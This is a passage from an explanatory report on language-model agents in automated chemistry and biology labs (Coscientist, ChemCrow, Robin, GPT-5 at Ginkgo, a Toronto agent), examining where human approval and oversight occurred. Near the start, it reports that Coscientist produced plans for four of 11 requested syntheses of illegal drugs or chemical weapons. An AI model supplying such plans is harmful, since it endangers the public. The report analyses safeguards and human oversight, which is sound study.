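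The article's abstract also mentions "reaction optimization". This was a test on stored data, much like Eve's simulated learning cycles. The team took two published datasets that listed the yield of every combination of conditions. GPT-4 proposed a combination, received the recorded yield, and tried again, up to 20 times. The main measure of success was:

score = (best yield so far − average yield) ÷ (highest possible yield − average yield)

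A score of 0 means a recipe is no better than average, and 1 means it is the best in the dataset. If the average yield were 40% and the highest 90%, a recipe with an 80% yield would score 0.8. On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 scored higher than standard Bayesian optimisation. The team could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen the data in training, though it argues that the model's first guesses would have been better if it had. The test shows that GPT-4 could use earlier results to choose the next recipe, but no robot carried out its choices.

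### The safety decisions that people kept

Before publishing, the Carnegie Mellon team tested whether Coscientist would plan syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It refused seven of the 11 requests and produced plans for the other four, none of which the team ran. Boiko and colleagues call the result alarming, and it shows that the model's own refusals were not an adequate safeguard at the time.

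People therefore kept control of three things:

- They decided which syntheses would never reach a laboratory.
- They withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States had regulations on artificial intelligence in science. They published a simpler version of the program and let the journal's reviewers use the original.
- They ran the model's calculations in an isolated part of the computer so that faulty code could not damage the rest.

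Boiko and colleagues also recommended that people review and approve "potentially sensitive experiments", especially those with harmful substances, and that specialists oversee what such a system does in the physical world. Under this proposal, people would approve single recipes, but only the risky ones, so a chemist would not have to approve an aspirin synthesis unless something about it raised concern. It matters a great deal who or what identifies the risky requests, because the model itself had let four of 11 through. The team suggested additional software to recognise harmful compounds that are not on any list, and considered monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that anyone can control remotely.

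### How ChemCrow asked for permission

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe a clear approval of a single recipe in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including a literature search, a price lookup and a reaction predictor. The model writes down what information is needed and names a tool. Software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step.

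One of the tools starts a synthesis on RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory that IBM runs over the internet. It works in five steps:

1. IBM's software plans a route to the requested compound.
2. It converts the route into a sequence of robot actions.
3. RoboRXN checks the sequence and returns any errors, such as too little solvent for a step.
4. GPT-4 changes the sequence and submits it again, until the check finds no errors.
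5. The tool asks the user for permission to launch the synthesis.

The fourth step replaced human work. Bran, Cox and colleagues explain in a 2023 version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that a person would otherwise have to fix the invalid steps before the robot could run. In ChemCrow the language model completed the recipe and the person only accepted or rejected it, whereas chemists at MIT both completed the recipe and decided whether to accept it.

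ChemCrow ran four syntheses this way. One made the insect repellent DEET, and the other three made known catalysts. The user had asked only for "an insect repellent" or for a catalyst for a particular reaction, so the software also picked the compound. All four gave the expected product. Since the tool requires permission before each launch, somebody must have given it at least four times. The article does not report what information the user saw when deciding, whether anyone ever refused, or how long the robot waited.

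ChemCrow also has safety checks that don't involve a person. When a user asks for a synthesis, the software looks for the compound on lists of chemical weapons, their ingredients and explosives, and stops if it matches a weapon or an ingredient of one. The software can also give the user a safety summary, which can affect the user's decision to approve the synthesis. GPT-4 may fill gaps in the safety database from its own knowledge, provided it says so. A user could therefore approve a synthesis partly on the basis of safety advice from the model that proposed it.

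The user may not have been the only person who checked the recipes. Bran and colleagues write that human operators and chemists heavily review and control the work on any automated chemistry platform, but they do not say what IBM's staff did for these four syntheses, so the staff's role is "not reported".

The ChemCrow team writes that a chemist with the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time. ChemCrow's contribution was to choose the tools and pass information between them.

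### Who did what in the search for a new dye

ChemCrow's fifth compound came from a different process, which the team presents as a collaboration between people and software. The goal was a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular wavelength. People supplied the data, told ChemCrow to train a model on them, and set a target wavelength of 369 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. ChemCrow cleaned the data, trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) and suggested a molecule.

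Someone then made the molecule and measured it. It absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target. Bran and colleagues call this approximately right. They do not report who made the molecule or whether a robot helped, and they do not describe feeding the measurement back to ChemCrow for a second attempt.

In the 2023 version, Bran and colleagues explained that they divided the work between people and software because some experiments are too difficult even for the most advanced self-driving laboratories. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people did the synthesis by hand. The software chose the candidate, and people defined the problem, collected the data and made sure the molecule was made and measured.

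The experiment produced a new compound with roughly the desired property. Because it tested only one suggestion, it can't show whether ChemCrow chose better than a chemist would have, or better than a random pick from similar molecules.

### How experts judged ChemCrow's answers

The team also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 written tasks, such as planning a drug synthesis or explaining a reaction. Four expert chemists scored the chemistry, the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (2024) gives the accuracy scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

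 The two systems scored about the same for reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both.

The experts preferred GPT-4's answers on a few easy tasks, including how to make DEET and paracetamol. Bran and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since recipes for such common compounds appear often in GPT-4's training data. ChemCrow did better on less familiar compounds, the ones a chemist would need help with.

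The team also had GPT-4 grade the same answers, and it scored those written without tools higher. It gave high marks to fluent, complete-looking text and missed factual errors that the chemists found. A laboratory could save time by letting a second model approve the first one's recipes, but with GPT-4 in both roles, the reviewer would have tended to approve confidently worded mistakes.

The scores apply to written answers. The sample of four judges and 14 tasks is also small, and the team acknowledges that its choice of tasks may have introduced bias.

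### What the three teams reported about time

None of the three articles gives a figure for time saved.

Coley and colleagues write that their approach substantially reduces manual effort and the work of gathering information, but they did not measure either reduction. They report that the search for a route took at most 30 seconds per compound. The robot's runs lasted from two hours to about 68 hours, according to MIT's *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture*, and the longest made five related blood-pressure drugs. Between the search and the run, chemists tested concentrations and residence times by hand. The article does not report how long that took, but it may well have been the longest stage.

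Stoughton and Chemistry World both report that Coscientist designed the cross-coupling procedure in less than four minutes, which is the only time figure for the system. Neither compares this with a chemist's time, and the figure excludes preparing the reagents, moving the plates and analysing the products. A chemist who already knew these standard reactions might need an hour to plan them and write the robot's code. Coscientist would then have saved less than an hour on an experiment that took considerably longer to prepare.

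Bran and colleagues give no times for ChemCrow's syntheses. The missing waiting time is unfortunate because their system has the clearest approval step.

### What has changed since GPT-4

GPT-4's weaknesses in these tests, such as needing a hint about colours or preferring fluent but wrong answers, date from 2023. The Coscientist and ChemCrow articles can't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 would do on the same tasks.

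In later laboratory work, including the Chalmers yeast study and the Toronto agent's measurements, language models have moved beyond single recipes. Robin, a system of language-model agents for biology, and a campaign that used GPT-5 at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran for several rounds, with people involved between rounds.

King argued in 2026 that machines can now automate each individual part of science, and that the main remaining problem is connecting the parts. He has spent decades building such systems, so he may be inclined to optimism. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from the same year, is more cautious. It describes most work with language models on catalysts as proof-of-concept demonstrations that depend on narrow tasks, carefully selected tools and "substantial human oversight". Both views can be right,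 since a model may handle every step of a recipe well in separate tests and still need a chemist to choose its tools and confirm what it made.

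## People between rounds: Robin and the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo Bioworks

In two later projects, unlike in Coscientist and ChemCrow, language models used the results of one round of experiments to choose the next. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system of agents that proposed drugs for an eye disease and interpreted the test results. FutureHouse's scientists did the laboratory work themselves, so the campaign was closed-loop but had no self-driving laboratory. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and used it to search for a cheaper way to make a protein.

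### How Robin got from a disease to 30 drugs

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries, and there are few treatments for it. Part of the damage occurs in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. The epithelial cells swallow and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and they do this less well in people with the disease.

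Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how the system reached that process from nothing more than the name of the disease:

1. Robin wrote general questions about the disease. Crow, an agent that searches the literature, answered them, and this stage covered 151 papers.
2. Robin listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and Crow wrote a report on a laboratory test for each.
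3. Another language model acted as judge, comparing the reports two at a time. The winner was a test of whether a drug makes the cells swallow more.
4. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon, an agent that does longer literature searches, wrote a detailed report on each.
5. The judge ranked the 30 drugs in the same way.

Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs. The judge compared 300 of them, chosen at random, so each drug took part in 20 comparisons on average. The drugs faced different opponents, which makes a simple count of wins unfair. The team therefore used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each drug a strength that best explains all the results:

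chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A drug of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. A drug's estimated strength rises more when it beats a strong drug than when it beats a weak one.

Before the ranking started, experts compared pairs of Robin's earlier suggestions, and the team had a third language model turn their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten matched the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, so it was more consistent, though not necessarily more correct. Ghareeb and colleagues do not report whether they measured the judge's agreement with the experts on the same comparisons that had gone into the instructions. If they did, the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

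### Who picked the drugs and ran the tests

The scientists accepted the judge's ranking but decided how many entries to test. They took the top five, which were exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. Nothing was tested on cells until they had made that choice, so it amounts to one approval for all five.

The number of drugs tested in the first round is uncertain, however. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports that the team tested ten. The preprint's list of drug concentrations contains 21 compounds, which would fit ten candidates in each of two rounds if the combination counts as one candidate. If the announcement is right, the preprint does not explain how people chose the other five.

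People also changed the experiment. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent pieces of photoreceptors, which these cells clear away in the eye. The team instead used beads made from *E. coli* bacteria, because these were available. The beads light up in the acidic compartments where cells digest what they have swallowed. A drug that helps cells swallow bacterial particles may also help them clear photoreceptor pieces, but the first rounds did not test that. Robin only outlined experiments, so people also worked out the protocol, including the doses. Where the literature gave several concentrations for a drug, they chose the highest.

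The scientists grew the cells until they covered the bottom of each well and left them for seven more days to mature. They then added the drugs, waited an hour, added the beads and waited three more hours. Finally, they ran the cells through a flow cytometer, which measures the light from each cell in turn.

An agent called Finch analysed the measurements only after a scientist had uploaded the files and told it what to do. The published instructions suggest a way to exclude dead cells and debris, and recommend a statistical test. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on experts writing such instructions. Finch may draw its boundaries differently each time, so Robin can start ten separate analyses of the same data and look for the conclusions they share.

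In the first round, Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, and a person who analysed the same data confirmed the result. Y-27632 blocks rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring which genes became more or less active in treated cells. People ran that experiment and did the first stage of data processing, and Finch did the rest. Finch found that the gene ABCA1 was about three times as active in the treated cells. ABCA1 encodes a pump that removes fats from cells, which may matter because cells affected by the disease handle fats poorly.

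Robin also used the first results to propose a second set of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. Ghareeb and colleagues do not report how many Robin proposed or how people chose the ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in cells that received only the solvent, while the human analysis gave 1.75 times. The team reports both figures without explaining the gap. The human analysis also subtracted background light, but there was little of it, and subtracting it from both groups would normally make the ratio larger. The comparison between the two ROCK inhibitors is uneven because the concentration of ripasudil was five times that of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues write that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

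The campaign therefore had two rounds of drug tests, with the gene experiment as a branch from the first. By design, the loop runs until a person is satisfied with a drug, so stopping was also a human decision. Robin supplied the mechanism, the type of test and the drugs, but people supplied the judge's preferences, the size of each batch, the beads, the doses and the instructions for the analysis, so the claim by Rodriques and colleagues that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" is too strong.

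### Whether the eye-disease finding was new

Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that other scientists questioned whether Robin had found anything new, pointing to earlier work that proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, said that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He also doubted the claims of full automation and stressed the need for human checks.

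FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. The earlier proposals that Ghareeb and colleagues cite concern the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina, and similar diseases. The team also said that the idea would have been very hard for people to reach without the agents. Andrew White, a FutureHouse co-founder, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because he took it to mean that people believed the idea.

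Much of the idea already existed. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had looked for compounds that increase phagocytosis in the same type of cell. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's literature search had also found a paper showing that Y-27632 does this in cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect that effect with dry macular degeneration and then suggest a related drug that doctors already use in the eye. This is a modest step, but useful if the drug works in patients.

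Robin's proposals for other diseases give a reason to check its claims of novelty. The team had it propose drugs for ten more conditions, and its published instructions asked for compounds that were new for each disease. Robin ranked ripasudil third for glaucoma. The same preprint notes that Japan has approved ripasudil for glaucoma, so a person who knows the field would remove it from the list in seconds.

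*Nature* published a revised version of the study in May 2026. *Robin*, a short summary by Ghareeb (2026), reports that the team had since confirmed results in cells taken more directly from human eyes. It also highlights a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock and which nobody, to the team's knowledge, had proposed for this disease. The preprint had listed KL001 among the tested drugs a year earlier, but its main text does not discuss it. Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, so there is no evidence yet that either drug helps patients.

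### What Robin's two and a half months include

Rodriques and colleagues report that the project took two and a half months, from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper. That period therefore includes building the software, both rounds of drug tests, the gene experiment and the writing, but not the earlier work on Crow, Falcon and Finch, which FutureHouse had developed separately. Ghareeb and colleagues do not give dates for the rounds. They expect Robin to speed up drug discovery compared with traditional approaches, but they did not compare it with a team that chose its own drugs.

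### How GPT-5 searched for cheaper protein

Laboratories usually make proteins by growing living cells that produce them. Cell-free protein synthesis takes the protein-making machinery out of the cells and runs it in a controlled mixture, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* explains. Scientists break open bacteria, keep the liquid contents (the lysate), and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. Companies use the method to make some drug ingredients, and researchers use it to test new protein designs quickly.

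Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a campaign to lower the cost of a standard test protein that glows green, so that an instrument can measure the amount from its light. The measure of success was:

cost per gram = cost of the ingredients per litre ÷ grams of protein per litre

The best published recipe, from a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues, cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein a litre, or $698 a gram. A new recipe could lower the cost per gram by using cheaper ingredients, making more protein, or both.

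GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. A plate has 384 small wells, enough for 78 mixtures with four copies of each, plus controls. Software converted each design into instructions for Ginkgo's robots, which combined the ingredients, kept the plate warm and measured the light. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed plates for the next round. It had no data for the first round, which the team numbers 0.

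| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | How designs were ranked | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Second language model | Some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Second language model | None reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Second language model | New reagents |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | No scoring | New reagents, DNA and lysate; software tools, more data and the 2025 preprint |
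| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No scoring | None reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring guide written by experts | The scoring guide |

The plates add up to 480, which matches the published figure. The mixtures add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues give 29,527 for the same six rounds and don't explain the difference. Their overall totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures presumably include follow-up tests.

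### What a plate design had to pass

The main check was a program that compared each design with fixed rules. Designs needed the right layout, controls and number of copies, and could use only reagents in stock and volumes the robots could dispense. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed from GPT-5 because some always failed.

The selection step for designs that passed changed during the campaign. In the first three rounds, a language model in the role of a senior scientist criticised each design. The team used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the language model's scores helped, because the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

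The team discovered that two of the 480 plates were badly flawed only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed a volume that the rules should have fixed, so the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and every well contained only glucose and ribose, so no protein could form.

Smith and colleagues do not report whether a person could reject a batch or ever did. They write that "we ranked and selected" the designs, but they describe only software checks and scores. Someone must have started each round, since two OpenAI researchers ran the design process and the team changed the set-up between several rounds. That gives six inferred approvals, one per round, the last covering 128 plates.

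A human reviewer would probably have spotted the plate of glucose and ribose at a glance. But reviewing all 480 plates at five minutes each would have taken 40 hours and saved two plates at most. Reviewing a sample of the plates, or a one-line summary of each, would have been a better use of a scientist's time.

### What people changed between rounds

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and supplies. Their list of contributions names eight people who did the loading and ran some experiments by hand, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Smith and colleagues do not report what decisions the monitors could make. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, because the team chose not to let GPT-5 write them.

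People did more to the experiment itself than the description suggests. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave very different results, with variation above 40% of the average on some plates. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook. People then diluted or reformulated several stock solutions and tested by hand how well they dispensed. The typical variation fell to 17%.

GPT-5 also kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list. The team asked it to rank them and bought those that suppliers sold, which excluded most of the enzymes. These purchases widened the candidate space during the campaign, whereas the Liverpool robot's software could drop ingredients but could not suggest new ones. Several of the added ingredients ended up in the best recipes. GPT-5 had suggested some of them, including cheaper building blocks for RNA, before the team gave it the 2025 preprint, which also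 reported that they were important.

The people made other changes on their own. After the third round (numbered 2), they switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the preprint. Cost and yield improved sharply in the next round. Because the team made all these changes at about the same time, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's designs and how much from the other changes, such as better lysate.

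### What the 40% saving compares

The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 baseline, and yielded 27% more of it. These costs cover only the ingredients, not labour, robot time or running GPT-5. All the researchers worked, or had worked, for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the study.

The headline result came from promising recipes that people took from the robots' plates and made again by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction and yields are higher. The best mixture yielded 3.04 grams a litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates used throughout the search. Tubes were a fair choice because Olsen and colleagues, whose published yield is the baseline, had used them too. But the comparison does not include a same-day measurement of their recipe with Ginkgo's lysate, so some of the difference between the two laboratories' yields could come from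 the lysate or from the way each laboratory works.

People also seem to have fixed the amounts of the two most expensive ingredients, lysate and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the cost of the baseline recipe. According to the team's methods, each reaction contained 25% lysate and a set amount of DNA unless otherwise noted, while the baseline contained 30% lysate and nearly twice as much DNA. The new mixture yields 3.04 grams a litre at $422 a gram, so it costs about $1,283 a litre, $393 less than the baseline. The team also reports that the cost of all the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 a gram. If that figure refers to the same mixture, those ingredients account for only about $65 of the $393 saving, and the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA.

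GPT-5 still deserves credit for finding mixtures that made more protein with less of both. That was harder than trimming the cheap ingredients, although the improved lysate and DNA template will have helped. The recipe does not suit every protein. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six were visible on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

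### Waiting for a decision, for hands or for biology

Neither team reports how long its campaign waited between rounds, or for what. The methods do show which delays were possible.

| What a round could wait for | Robin | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Seven days for full-grown cells to mature, then about four hours of treatment | Usually 20 hours of incubation |
| Hands | All the laboratory work | Preparing ingredients, loading, unloading and tests by hand |
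| A decision | Choosing drugs from the ranking | Choosing new reagents and tools, and starting each round |
| Reported waiting time | None | None |

Growing cells could have limited the speed of Robin's campaign. If the team had started growing them only after choosing each round's drugs, the two rounds would have taken more than two weeks of the two and a half months. But the cells were the same whichever drugs came next, so the scientists could have started a new plate while waiting for Robin's analysis or a delivery. They do not report whether they did. Choosing five drugs from a ranked list can take minutes, and ordering them can take days.

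Incubation accounts for very little of the six months that the Ginkgo campaign lasted. Six rounds of 20 hours take five days, so even with a good deal of repetition within a round, most of the time must have gone on something else. Some of it went on waiting for machines. When the laboratory was busy, plates that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30.

The campaign also sped up. The last three rounds took two months for 238 plates, or about four a day. That leaves about four months for the 242 plates in the first three rounds, or about two a day. People did much of their work on stock solutions, new reagents, DNA and lysate in those first four months, which suggests that manual work and supplies slowed the campaign more than incubation did. The team may also have needed time at the start to connect GPT-5 to the robots, or had less access to the machines.

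OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. But each round includes thinking, pipetting, deliveries and incubation, and a faster designer shortens only the thinking. Smith and colleagues believe their scale and speed would have been impossible without an autonomous laboratory, but they did not run a comparison.

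We could answer the question if we knew when, in each round, the results arrived, a person or program settled the next batch, the materials were ready, and the measurements finished. Ginkgo probably has records of most of these times, because its software recorded the actual incubation time of each plate and passed it to GPT-5 in the later rounds.

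## One approval for a whole campaign: the Toronto measurement agent

Liu and colleagues published a log of one small campaign in Toronto, the kind of record that is missing for Robin and Ginkgo. It shows when a researcher sent a message or changed a setting, when the agent requested a measurement, and when software blocked a request. The agent chose which finished samples to measure and interpreted the results. A researcher approved the campaign's limits once, after which the agent needed no permission for individual measurements.

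### Twenty-eight reactions on one plate

The campaign compared ways of making 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an azo compound. Like many dyes, it has two carbon rings linked by a pair of nitrogen atoms. Chemists already knew how to make it by joining two molecules of p-toluidine with an oxidant, a chemical that takes electrons from others. The team wanted to find out which oxidant gave the most product, and at what strength.

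The campaign tested six oxidant systems: hydrogen peroxide, Oxone, ammonium persulfate, potassium permanganate, and bleach with each of two helper compounds, TEMPO and TEMPOL. Each system filled four wells of a plate, at nominal strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents (units of oxidant per unit of p-toluidine). Four control wells brought the total to 28.

The agent proposed this screen from the reagents in the laboratory, and experimental chemists reviewed it. Liu and colleagues do not report what the chemists changed, and elsewhere in the article they credit people with designing the plate. People pipetted the ingredients by hand, left the plate to react for 16 hours, stopped the reactions, and filtered each sample by hand into a new plate before the agent began its measurements.

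The instrument combines a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph pushes a sample through a packed tube, and different compounds come out at different times. A light detector and the mass spectrometer record each one as it emerges. The strength of the product's signal is not a fair measure by itself, because filtering by hand dilutes some samples more than others. The team therefore added the same amount of another compound, acetanilide, to every well, and the agent scored the wells by a ratio:

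score = product signal ÷ acetanilide signal

If a sample ends up twice as dilute as its neighbour, both signals halve and the score stays the same.

Measuring how much p-toluidine had disappeared would have been easier but misleading, because the bleach systems used up nearly all of it and made little of the azo compound.

### What the researcher agreed to

The researcher described the goal in a chat window, and the agent drafted the limits of the campaign. An approval card then showed the objective, the wells the agent could measure, the measuring method and the maximum number of injections. Nothing in the campaign could run until the researcher clicked "Approve".

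A separate switch enables the agent to act, and both the card and the switch are sign-offs. The card covers one campaign up to a fixed number of injections, while the switch also lets the agent submit single injections outside any campaign until somebody turns it off.

After these two steps, the loop ran without a person. When a measurement finished, a monitoring program copied the file into the project folder and started the agent again. The agent used ordinary analysis software to extract the signals, recorded the score, and then either picked another well, repeated a doubtful measurement, or ended the campaign.

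The agent could not send commands to the instrument directly. Software checked each request against the approved wells, method and number of injections, and a second program managed the instrument's queue. These checks did not assess whether an experiment was dangerous. That mattered little here because people had finished the reactions before the agent measured anything, but it would matter if an agent could order new reactions under the same kind of approval.

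### What the log recorded

The agent submitted 31 sample injections, and the campaign approval covered only 20 of them. The other 11, over a third of the total, measured single wells before the researcher approved the card, so they did not count towards its limit. The switch presumably authorised them, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the researcher looked at each one.

Of the 20 campaign injections, 16 measured a well for the first time and four were repeats. The agent chose the order and decided which wells to repeat.

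Software blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, all in the first 52 minutes. Only one of these needed a person. The agent had tried to inject a sample before the switch was on, so it posted the request in the chat and the researcher turned on the switch. The other 11 were traffic problems, and the agent adjusted its requests without help:

- Three requests were for a well already in the queue.
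- Three repeated an identical request.
- Two tried to start a campaign that already existed.
- Two came while another session was using the instrument.
- One came when the queue was full.

None of the 12 involved an unapproved well, a different method or an injection over the limit. The log shows that the checks caught clumsy requests, but the agent never tried to exceed the researcher's limits. Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button.

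The longest gap between the researcher's messages was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This is good evidence that the loop did not wait for a person. Requiring sign-off for every well would probably have held up the queue until the researcher returned. The researcher could still have been following the campaign on screen without sending a message.

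Part of the gap is also unexplained in the log's published summary. The team assumed 15 minutes per injection in its later simulations. At that rate, 16 results would take four hours, less than half the gap. The instrument may have been busy with other samples, or the agent may have finished long before the researcher wrote again.

| What people did | When | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the proposed screen | Before the plate was made | Decision; formal approval not reported |
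| Made and filtered the 28 samples | Before the campaign | Manual step |
| Turned on the agent's switch | In the first 52 minutes | Sign-off |
| Approved the campaign's limits | In the first 52 minutes | Sign-off |
| Asked for every well and raised the limit | About 20 minutes after approval | Decision outside the approval step |
| Asked for two failed wells again | After the last campaign injection | Decision |
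| Checked the product and the ranking | After the campaign | After-the-fact checking |

The two failed wells never gave usable data. Neither showed an acetanilide peak, so the samples had probably been lost during manual filtering. The agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. When the researcher asked to rerun them, the agent resubmitted one, but the software blocked the request because somebody was operating the instrument directly. The log contains no further attempt on the other well.

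### What the measurements established

Potassium permanganate produced the most azo compound, and the best well contained it at the highest strength. No other oxidant produced more than about 8% as much. Three of the others were too close to rank, given a measurement uncertainty of about 13%.

The best strength is less certain than the best oxidant. On a scale where the best well is 100, the four permanganate wells scored 30, 78, 27 and 100 as the strength increased. With only one well per condition, this variation could be real chemistry or a fault in one of the samples. Even the best well reached only about 30% of the theoretical yield.

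People checked the conclusions after the agent had made its measurements, as with Adam, so the checks could not have delayed the measurements. They measured the same peaks with the manufacturer's software, and permanganate again came out far ahead. Three organic chemists reviewed the evidence for the product's identity, and the team made a reference sample of the compound, which behaved the same way in the instrument.

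### A limit that lasted twenty minutes

The researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, then about 20 minutes later asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The original limit was already enough, because only 16 of the plate's 28 wells had yet to be measured, which left four injections for repeats. Liu and colleagues don't explain the change, but the researcher may have raised the limit because the plate had more than 20 wells.

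The request to measure every well changed the campaign more than raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. With 20 injections and no such request, the agent would have had to judge which wells were worth measuring. The researcher had now taken back that decision, the main scientific one, and the agent could choose only the order and the repeats within the limit of 30.

Approval in advance depends on the researcher knowing at the start what the campaign should do. Here the researcher did not, even though the plate size was known and chemists already understood the reaction. Approving each batch lets people change their minds regularly, but with one approval for the whole campaign, they need another way to do so. The Toronto software had none, so the researcher's change went straight into the campaign record. The software would have enforced 30 as strictly as 20, but it did not require anyone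 to approve the new number.

This did no harm in a campaign where each injection used a tiny amount of an existing sample. If the limit had counted expensive or hazardous reactions instead, it would have offered much less protection, because anyone with access to the record could raise it. Requiring approval for changes would have added one click for the researcher.

*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from the same Toronto group, describes a more orderly way to change limits. The agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at a chosen angle, working in small steps that the operator explicitly approved. The search allowed up to 60% ethanol, but the robot could reach only about 50%. Once the operator agreed, the agent opened a new campaign with the lower limit and carried over the 13 valid results. The session took 2 hours and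 38 minutes. The paper does not report how much of that time was spent waiting for approval.

Correcting a limit does not undo what the software has already learned from the wrong one. The program had recorded the impossible 60% mixture as an angle of 180°, an extremely bad result. Its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, although the best result eventually came from the highest concentration the robot could make. The agent later found a similar problem with failed measurements, and the operator approved another new campaign that treated them as missing.

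Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, recorded a change to their campaign properly but still had trouble with it. Their robot in Liverpool was testing catalysts that make hydrogen under light, and the best samples were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure. After 20 batches, the team cut the exposure from 60 minutes to 15 and explained this to the language model in a written instruction. The software kept each version of the instructions and could return the campaign to an earlier state. The model accounted for the change at first, but nine batches later it went back to a recipe that had been best at 60 minutes, and the mistake affected the rest of that run. A record lets people trace an amendment, but somebody still has to check that the agent keeps following it.

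### Replaying the plate with fewer measurements

Since the agent had measured every well, the live campaign could not show whether it was good at choosing wells. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the campaign with a simulated instrument, which returned the file from the real measurement whenever the agent requested a well. Eve's simulated cycles had worked similarly.

The team ran 23 simulated campaigns with limits from 1 to 28 injections. They ran three campaigns for most limits, but one each for 20 and 28. A campaign succeeded if the agent correctly named the best well.

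| Injection limit | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 or more | 11 of 11 | 43% or more |

The agent typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. If the 28 wells were injected in random order, the best one would come up at injection 14.5 on average. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because three random selections of eight wells would all include the best one only about 2% of the time.

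At 15 minutes per injection, reaching the best well 7.5 injections earlier saves nearly two hours. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign with a limit of 8 to 24 injections, so most of the saving remained. This is the study's only speed figure with a baseline, which is random order rather than a person.

With a limit of 28 injections, the agent instead went through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at its 21st injection, even though its instructions told it to use as few injections as possible. That was a single campaign, so it may not be typical. If it is, a generous limit changes how the agent searches, and a researcher who adds ten injections as a safety margin may get a slower answer. In the live campaign, the researcher had asked for full coverage, so the effect didn't matter.

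### How hard the task was

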